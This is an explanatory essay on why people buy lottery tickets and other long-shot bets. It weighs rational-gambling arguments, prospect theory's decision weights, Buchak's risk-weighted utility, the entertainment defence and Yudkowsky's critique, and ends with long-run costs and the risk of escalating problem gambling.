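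The economists Martin Bailey, Mancur Olson and Paul Wonnacott raised a more general objection to Friedman and Savage in 1980, arguing that people with an upward-bending utility curve could save and borrow instead of gambling. Suppose someone earns $40,000 a year and would accept a coin toss between living on $30,000 and living on $50,000. That person could instead spend $30,000 in half of the years and $50,000 in the others. If all years count equally, this gives the same average utility without risk, and a patient person who saves first also earns interest.

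This works well for a holiday or a car, but it doesn't help someone whose deadline is close, whose goal costs more than they could ever save, or who can't get a bank loan. The case for gambling is strongest under these same conditions, so the objection narrows the argument more than it refutes it.

### Buying the chance cheaply

Even someone with no alternative to gambling should look for the least expensive gamble. The table compares ways of turning $1,000 into $100,000, ignoring tax.

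| Gamble | Chance of reaching $100,000 |
|---|---|
| One fair bet | 1% |
| Bold play on red at American roulette | 0.7% |
| One bet at 99 to 1 that loses half the stake on average | 0.5% |
| One bet at 99 to 1 that loses 60 percent on average | 0.4% |

Roulette is a better bet than many of the assets people buy to reach a target they cannot reach by saving. Lottery-like stocks that trail the market but roughly break even may cost even less on average, though few rise a hundredfold.

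Modern prize-linked savings accounts cost less than any of these, because savers give up only their interest. If $1,000 earns 3 percent a year, the $30 of interest could buy, at fair odds, a 0.03 percent chance of $100,000. That chance is much smaller than the roulette player's, but the saver still has the $1,000 and can try again the next year.

Many small bets can serve a distant goal only if a single win is enough to reach it. Someone who spends $1,000 on separate $1 tickets that each pay $100 has no realistic chance of reaching $100,000, because every ticket would have to win. If each ticket instead has a 1 in 200,000 chance of paying $100,000, a thousand of them give about a 0.5 percent chance, as good as one $1,000 bet with the same house edge. Scratch cards and daily bets with modest prizes rarely pay enough in one win to reach such a goal.

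People who buy lottery tickets often don't seem to be following a plan of either kind. *Myopic risk-seeking* (Haisley, Mostafa and Loewenstein, 2008) found in two experiments that low-income participants were more likely to buy tickets when they decided on them one at a time than when they decided how many to buy altogether. Someone gambling deliberately would decide on the total first.

Mistaken beliefs about returns are especially harmful to people near a target. In one simulation, Arkolakis and colleagues suppose an investor expects cryptocurrency to return 40 percent a year when the true average is 20 percent. The mistake costs an investor without a special goal the equivalent of about 2 percent of net worth. It can cost an investor close to affording a home up to 8 percent, because they stake more and may miss out on a home they could have bought safely.

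### When other people bear the loss

Some gambles are attractive because the gambler doesn't pay for all the losses. Limited liability means a company's shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to repay its debts. Suppose a company has $90 million and owes $100 million tomorrow. If it does nothing, its lenders get $90 million and its shareholders get nothing.

Now suppose the managers can stake the company's money on a venture with a 10 percent chance of leaving it with $200 million and a 90 percent chance of leaving it with $50 million. The average result is $65 million, a loss of 28 percent. The gamble is still rational for the shareholders, whose expected payoff rises from nothing to $10 million, but only because the lenders bear the loss. The lenders' expected repayment falls from $90 million to $55 million.

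Households can do something similar with credit. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, warns that borrowers who use credit cards to fund sports bets, memecoins and very short-dated options look to lenders like other customers in financial difficulty. In the Korean data, heavy users of cryptocurrency apps became about 20 percent more likely to fall behind on their debts after prices crashed in 2022, though from a rate of only 0.23 percent. Borrowers who can't repay may have a damaged credit record for years, so they are less protected than shareholders. Whatever protection they do have shifts losses to someone who didn't choose the gamble.

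## Paying for a small chance: preference, mistake or pleasure

Many people buy long shots with no particular target and nobody else to bear the losses. If they know that the bet loses money on average, a utility function that flattens as wealth grows can't justify the purchase. But they may give small chances more weight than standard theory allows, or enjoy owning the ticket. They may also be wrong about the odds, in which case the purchase is a mistake.

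### The weight of a 1 percent chance

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, an account of how people actually choose between risky options. In it, people think in gains and losses instead of total wealth, and feel a loss more than an equal gain. They also multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which can differ from its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave a formula for the weight of a gain that has probability *p*:

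*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

They estimated γ from the choices of 25 graduate students, and the median was 0.61. For a 1 percent chance, *p*^γ is 0.0603 and (1 − *p*)^γ is 0.9939, so

*w*(0.01) = 0.0603 / 1.0542^(1/0.61) ≈ 0.055.

A 1 percent chance therefore counts as if it were about 5.5 percent.

| Probability | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 13% |
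| 50% | 42% |
| 99% | 91% |

The students valued a 1 percent chance of $200 at a median of $10, five times its average payoff. Doubling the prize to $400 raised the median only to $12. When the chance of a gain was 10 percent or less, they valued the gamble above its average payoff 78 percent of the time.

The formula is least reliable for the smallest probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman said it fits well for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, and warned that people may either greatly overweight very small chances or ignore them. The formula gives a one-in-a-million chance a weight about 220 times its probability, but that extrapolates far beyond anything they tested.

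A person who fits Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates for gains and losses would buy a $1 ticket with a 1 percent chance of paying $100, but would narrowly refuse it if the chance were half a percent. The lowest chance this person would accept is about 0.52 percent, at which the average loss is about 48 percent of the stake. The result is the same for a $10,000 ticket that pays $1 million. Prospect theory can therefore explain why someone buys a long shot, but this version gives no reason to keep the stake small.

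### How a taste for long shots raises prices

Barberis and Huang (2007), in *Stocks as Lotteries*, worked out how assets would be priced if all investors chose this way. If returns follow a normal distribution, which has no skewness, assets can have the same prices as in the standard model, but adding one small, positively skewed asset changes this result.

In Barberis and Huang's main example, an asset has a 9 percent chance of paying $10 and otherwise pays nothing, so its average payoff is 90 cents. The payoff is unrelated to the rest of the market, and cash earns 2 percent. Ordinary risk-averse investors would pay about 88 cents for the asset. The investors in Barberis and Huang's model pay 92.5 cents, so they lose 2.7 percent on average.

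Investors with identical preferences don't all buy the lottery-like stock. Some hold none, while others put 8.6 cents into it for every dollar they hold in the rest of the stock market, and both groups are equally satisfied. A much smaller position would reduce the average return without making the investor's total wealth noticeably more like a lottery. A much larger one would add more risk than the bigger jackpot could make up for.

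The overpricing disappears if the asset isn't skewed enough. In the example, that happens when the chance of winning rises above about 10.5 percent. At 20 percent, the asset earns the same average return as cash.

The model may explain the poor returns on lottery-like stocks, but investors who overestimated the chance of a big gain could push prices up in the same way. The model is also a weak argument for keeping a tiny speculative position for its skewness, because its buyers hold enough of the asset to change the shape of their whole portfolio's returns.

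### Telling taste from misjudgement

Barberis and Huang stress that decision weights aren't beliefs. Someone can prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of $5,000 to a certain $5 while knowing exactly how unlikely the prize is. Learning the true odds should change the decision of someone who has misjudged them, but not of someone who likes long shots.

Tversky and Kahneman's experiment suggests that people can overweight small probabilities even when they are shown the odds and the average payoff. The computer displayed both for each gamble, so students who valued a 1 percent chance of $200 at $10 could see that it was worth $2 on average. However, the students received a flat $25 for taking part, so overvaluing a gamble cost them nothing.

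Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, studied racetrack gamblers, who risk their own money, using records of 6.4 million starts in US horse races between 1992 and 2001. Bets at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61 percent of the amount staked on average, while bets on the favourite lost 5.5 percent. Gamblers might accept the larger loss because they know the odds and like risk, or because they give small chances too much weight. Data on single-winner bets can't separate the two explanations, since either can be made to fit the returns exactly.

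Snowberg and Wolfers therefore looked at more complicated bets, such as the exacta, which pays if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order. Simple bets on horses at 4 to 1 and 9 to 1 gave similar returns. If gamblers weight the chances for first and second place separately, an exacta on those two horses should also give similar returns in either order. If they instead like risk, they should accept a lower return on the less likely order.

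The weighting explanation came closer to the actual price for 58 percent of exactas and 71 percent of trifectas, which require picking the first three horses in order. The result also counts against some explanations based on pleasure, because if long odds brought more excitement or bragging rights, gamblers would price these bets as if they liked risk.

Snowberg and Wolfers call the better-supported explanation "misperceptions", but they acknowledge that the same weights could represent a preference. Their test can't show whether a gambler mistakes a 1 percent chance for 5 percent or knows the true chance and bets anyway. The test also works only if gamblers judge a combined bet one step at a time. If they first worked out the overall chance, both explanations would predict the same prices.

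Judging bets in steps is itself hard to defend. Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives a single 1 percent chance a weight of 5.5 percent. Winning two successive 10 percent bets is equally likely, but multiplying their weights gives only 3.5 percent. A gambler who weights each step would pay over a third less for the same chance because it was described as two steps.

Survey evidence points more directly to mistakes. The economist Benjamin Lockwood and co-authors found that Americans who were worse with numbers and statistical reasoning spent more on lotteries. These and other signs of bias statistically accounted for 43 percent of lottery purchases, leaving more than half unexplained. Even the 43 percent may not be caused by misunderstanding, since people who struggle with statistics may differ in other ways. On Polymarket, even experienced traders lost money on long shots, which could mean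 that they enjoy such bets or that they learn little from experience.

### Can the weighting be rational?

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that rational people can differ in how much weight they give to small chances of good outcomes. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a risk function, *r*, to a person's beliefs and utility function. For a bet with two outcomes, where *p* is the chance of the better one, the value is

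utility of the worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (utility of the better outcome − utility of the worse outcome).

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*². If money has linear utility, that person values a 2 percent chance of $100 at 4 cents, and so refuses to pay $1 for it even though it pays $2 on average.

A risk function favours long shots if *r*(*p*) is greater than *p* when *p* is small. Someone with *r*(*p*) = √*p* would pay about $7 for a half-percent chance of $100, but would also pay about $71 for an even chance of $100. Most lottery players don't behave that way. A curve like Tversky and Kahneman's, which is above *p* for small chances and below it for large ones, can describe someone who likes long shots but is otherwise cautious.

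Buchak argues that a person who takes a gamble receives one outcome, not the average, so it can be reasonable to care about how the possible outcomes are spread. One person may put more weight on avoiding the worst outcome, and another on keeping a chance of a wonderful one. On this view, a buyer who knows the odds and accepts losing money on average has not necessarily made a mistake.

The usual objection is that such preferences violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom implies that if two options give the same result in some circumstance, that result shouldn't affect the choice between them. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by giving 156 money managers two choices that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones share index:

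| Choice | Change below 30 points | 30 to 35 points | Above 35 points | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, safe option | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
| First pair, gamble | $25,000 | $0 | $75,000 | 32% |
| Second pair, safer option | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| Second pair, gamble | $0 | $0 | $75,000 | 77% |

The pairs differ only in what happens when the change is below 30 points, and in that case both options in a pair pay the same. Yet 53 percent of the managers chose the safe option in the first pair and the gamble in the second. Buchak can reply that the first pair includes a guaranteed $25,000, and that someone can reasonably value a guarantee as a feature of the whole option. Critics answer that only one of the circumstances will happen, so what the person would have received in another is irrelevant.

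Violating the axiom can also cost money. Suppose someone has linear utility, uses Tversky and Kahneman's curve as their risk function, and holds a 10 percent chance of winning $20, which they value at $3.73. A dealer offers to exchange it, for a $1 fee, for a ticket that gives a 10 percent chance of $100 in a second draw if the first one succeeds. The person values this overall 1 percent chance of $100 at $5.53, so they pay the fee.

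If the first draw succeeds, the ticket is a 10 percent chance of $100, which the person now values at only $18.63, so they accept the dealer's offer of $19. After the $1 fee they have $18, when they could have had $20. If the first draw fails, they are still worse off, because they have paid the $1 fee and would otherwise have lost nothing.

A person can avoid this trap by planning ahead. Someone who foresees selling the ticket for $19 will refuse to pay for the first exchange, but this means giving up a ticket they would like to hold to the end. Someone else might pay the fee and then refuse to sell, as planned, even though they prefer the offer at the time. Defenders of Buchak's theory find these drawbacks acceptable, while critics think they show that the preferences themselves are faulty.

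A taste for single long shots may not justify buying them regularly. With the same risk function, a single 0.5% chance of $100 is worth $3.72, so a $1 ticket looks like a bargain. But a thousand such tickets from separate draws are worth only about $470 to someone who considers them together, because the total winnings are fairly predictable. That person should refuse to pay $1,000 for all of them. The low-income participants who bought more tickets when they decided on them one at a time may have been responding to this difference.

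### A dollar for a daydream

The entertainment defence doesn't depend on an unusual attitude to probability. In *Lotteries, Liberty and Legislation*, Cohen (2000) argues that people buy lottery tickets for a sense of possibility, especially of escaping their current lives, rather than to build wealth. *A Defense of Lotteries* (2010), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, compares the cost with other ways of imagining a different life. If a $1 ticket provides an hour of daydreaming, it costs less per hour than a $12 film that lasts two or three hours or a $25 book that takes ten hours to read.

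People can daydream without a ticket, but the post argues that many find this hard and that a real chance of winning, however small, makes it easier. The blogger had never bought a ticket because they couldn't believe in the fantasy.

On this account, the pleasure comes between buying the ticket and learning the result. Experimental evidence partly fits this. When offered two real lottery tickets, most people prefer one in each of two draws to both in the same draw, and a substantial number prefer to wait longer for the result.

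The pleasure of a lottery ticket may depend little on the chance of winning. CFA Institute (2013) quotes Kahneman as saying that excitement grows with the prize but doesn't shrink with the probability. The chance of winning the Powerball jackpot was 1 in 292.2 million in 2016, according to the Boston Fed's *The Scratch Ticket and the Numbers Game*. If Kahneman is right, buyers would enjoy the ticket about as much if the chance were a tenth of that.

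The pleasure of a daydream also justifies only limited spending. One reader of Yudkowsky's writing on lotteries pointed out that a ticket might buy a minute of fantasy, but nine more tickets don't buy nine more minutes. Someone who spends $2 on a draw may be paying for a daydream, but someone who spends $100 on it probably has another reason, such as believing that the extra tickets make a win likely.

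### Is the daydream a waste?

Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that lotteries waste hope as well as money. A person who dreams about a jackpot is dreaming about something that will almost certainly not happen and that they cannot bring about. They could instead dream about going to technical school, starting a business or getting a promotion, and those dreams might lead them to act.

One reader objected that superhero comics also sell fantasies, at a higher price and with no chance of coming true, yet few people call reading them self-destructive. This reader bought occasional lottery tickets, put far more money into index funds, and thought that dreaming about wealth made saving more appealing. Another reader said that a little daydreaming can be pleasant even if a lot is harmful, just as a pinch of salt can improve a soup that a tablespoon would ruin. This second reader also thought someone could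 spend ten minutes on the lottery and another ten planning a promotion.

Yudkowsky's objection depends on whether daydreaming about a lottery win displaces daydreaming about achievable goals, and neither side offered data on this. If it does, buyers lose much more than the ticket price, but any other pastime that distracts people from their ambitions has the same drawback. The objections don't refute a weaker version of his argument, which is that people can choose what to daydream about, so they may as well choose something they can work towards.

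In a follow-up, *New Improved Lottery*, Yudkowsky (2007) tried to show that the entertainment defence leads to an absurd conclusion. He imagined a lottery that people enter once for a dollar and that pays out at a random moment, on average once every five years, so a player could hope for the winning phone call at any minute for years. If players want daydreams, this lottery should be far better value than an ordinary one. Yudkowsky thought it would instead keep people staring at their phones when they could be working or doing homework.

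The example is a good argument against unlimited daydreaming, but someone who defends buying an occasional ticket can accept it. People may also get bored. A reader who owned some of Britain's Premium Bonds, a form of prize-linked savings with regular draws, doubted that most holders lived in blissful anticipation.

Volatile investments resemble Yudkowsky's imaginary lottery more than ordinary lottery tickets do. One reader said part of the pleasure of owning Bitcoin was that its price could rise hugely at any time. An investor can check the price all day, which is more entertaining for the money but also more distracting.

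### What the pleasure costs over 30 years

Suppose someone has $100,000 in savings that would otherwise earn 7 percent a year and grow to about $761,000 after 30 years. The table shows how much each way of paying for the pleasure of a long shot would reduce that total, on average. It ignores lottery prizes, which would lower the net cost of the tickets. It assumes, as in the earlier example of a 5 percent share, that the stocks trail the person's other investments by 12 percentage points a year.

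| Way of paying for the pleasure | Cost after 30 years | Equivalent weekly spending |
|---|---|---|
| One $2 ticket, bought today | $15 | none |
| A $2 ticket every week | $9,800 | $2 |
| 1% of savings always in lottery-like stocks | $25,000 | $5 |
| 5% of savings always in lottery-like stocks | $118,000 | $24 |
| 5% of savings spent each year on contracts that lose 60% | $468,000 | $95 |

Keeping a fixed percentage of savings in lottery-like stocks costs more as the savings grow, but it may not bring more pleasure. A 5 percent share costs someone with $10,000 saved about as much as a weekly lottery ticket, and it costs someone with $1 million the equivalent of $240 a week. A wealthy investor who wants only the excitement could get it by investing a fixed dollar amount instead.

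Stocks can offer pleasures that a lottery ticket doesn't, such as following a company or talking about it with friends. The less the stocks trail the market, the less they cost the investor, but an investor who counts on a smaller shortfall needs evidence of skill.

Someone who buys one Powerball ticket a week for 30 years has about a 1 in 187,000 chance of winning the jackpot, so a player who doesn't enjoy the wait gets almost nothing for the money. The Boston Fed notes that the burden is greater for poorer households, which spend a larger share of their income on tickets.

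### Whether small bets stay small

The entertainment defence assumes that spending stays within limits. A person with a gambling problem keeps betting despite serious harm to their finances, relationships or health, and often raises the stakes or tries to win back losses. For that person, the cost of the first small bet is a poor predictor of how much the habit will eventually cost.

Even moderate growth in spending greatly increases the total cost. If the person who buys a $2 ticket each week raises their spending by 10 percent a year, they will spend about $32 a week in the thirtieth year. The total cost after 30 years rises from $9,800 to about $34,000.

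Trading records show that people who favour long shots tend to keep buying them. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe ranked Polymarket accounts by how strongly they had favoured long shots in the past. The top tenth of accounts made 26.6 percent of all long-shot purchases in the following month. These buyers lost about the same share of their money on long shots as other buyers did, so they weren't unusually bad at choosing them.

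Persistent buying is evidence of a lasting taste or habit, not of escalating spending, since someone who spends the same $5 every month counts as a persistent buyer. The records don't identify the source of the money, which could be an entertainment budget, a pension or a credit card. One person can also use several accounts, so spending that looks steady in one account may be growing overall.

Some early studies of racetrack betting, based on small samples, found that gamblers bet more on long shots in the last race of the day, when most were losing and wanted to break even. Snowberg and Wolfers found no significant difference between the last race and the others in their much larger sample. But their result concerns the average bettor, and a small group chasing losses might barely affect the odds.

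A lottery can benefit most players while harming a small group. Lockwood and co-authors estimated, using a model based on their survey, that the current design of large US lotteries makes people better off overall, after allowing for bias, but may harm heavy spenders. Someone who has spent $2 a week for years without wanting to spend more has some evidence that they are not in the group at risk. A new investor whose account offers new long shots at any hour doesn't have that evidence yet. A fixed limit on deposits would protect them better than a limit on each bet.
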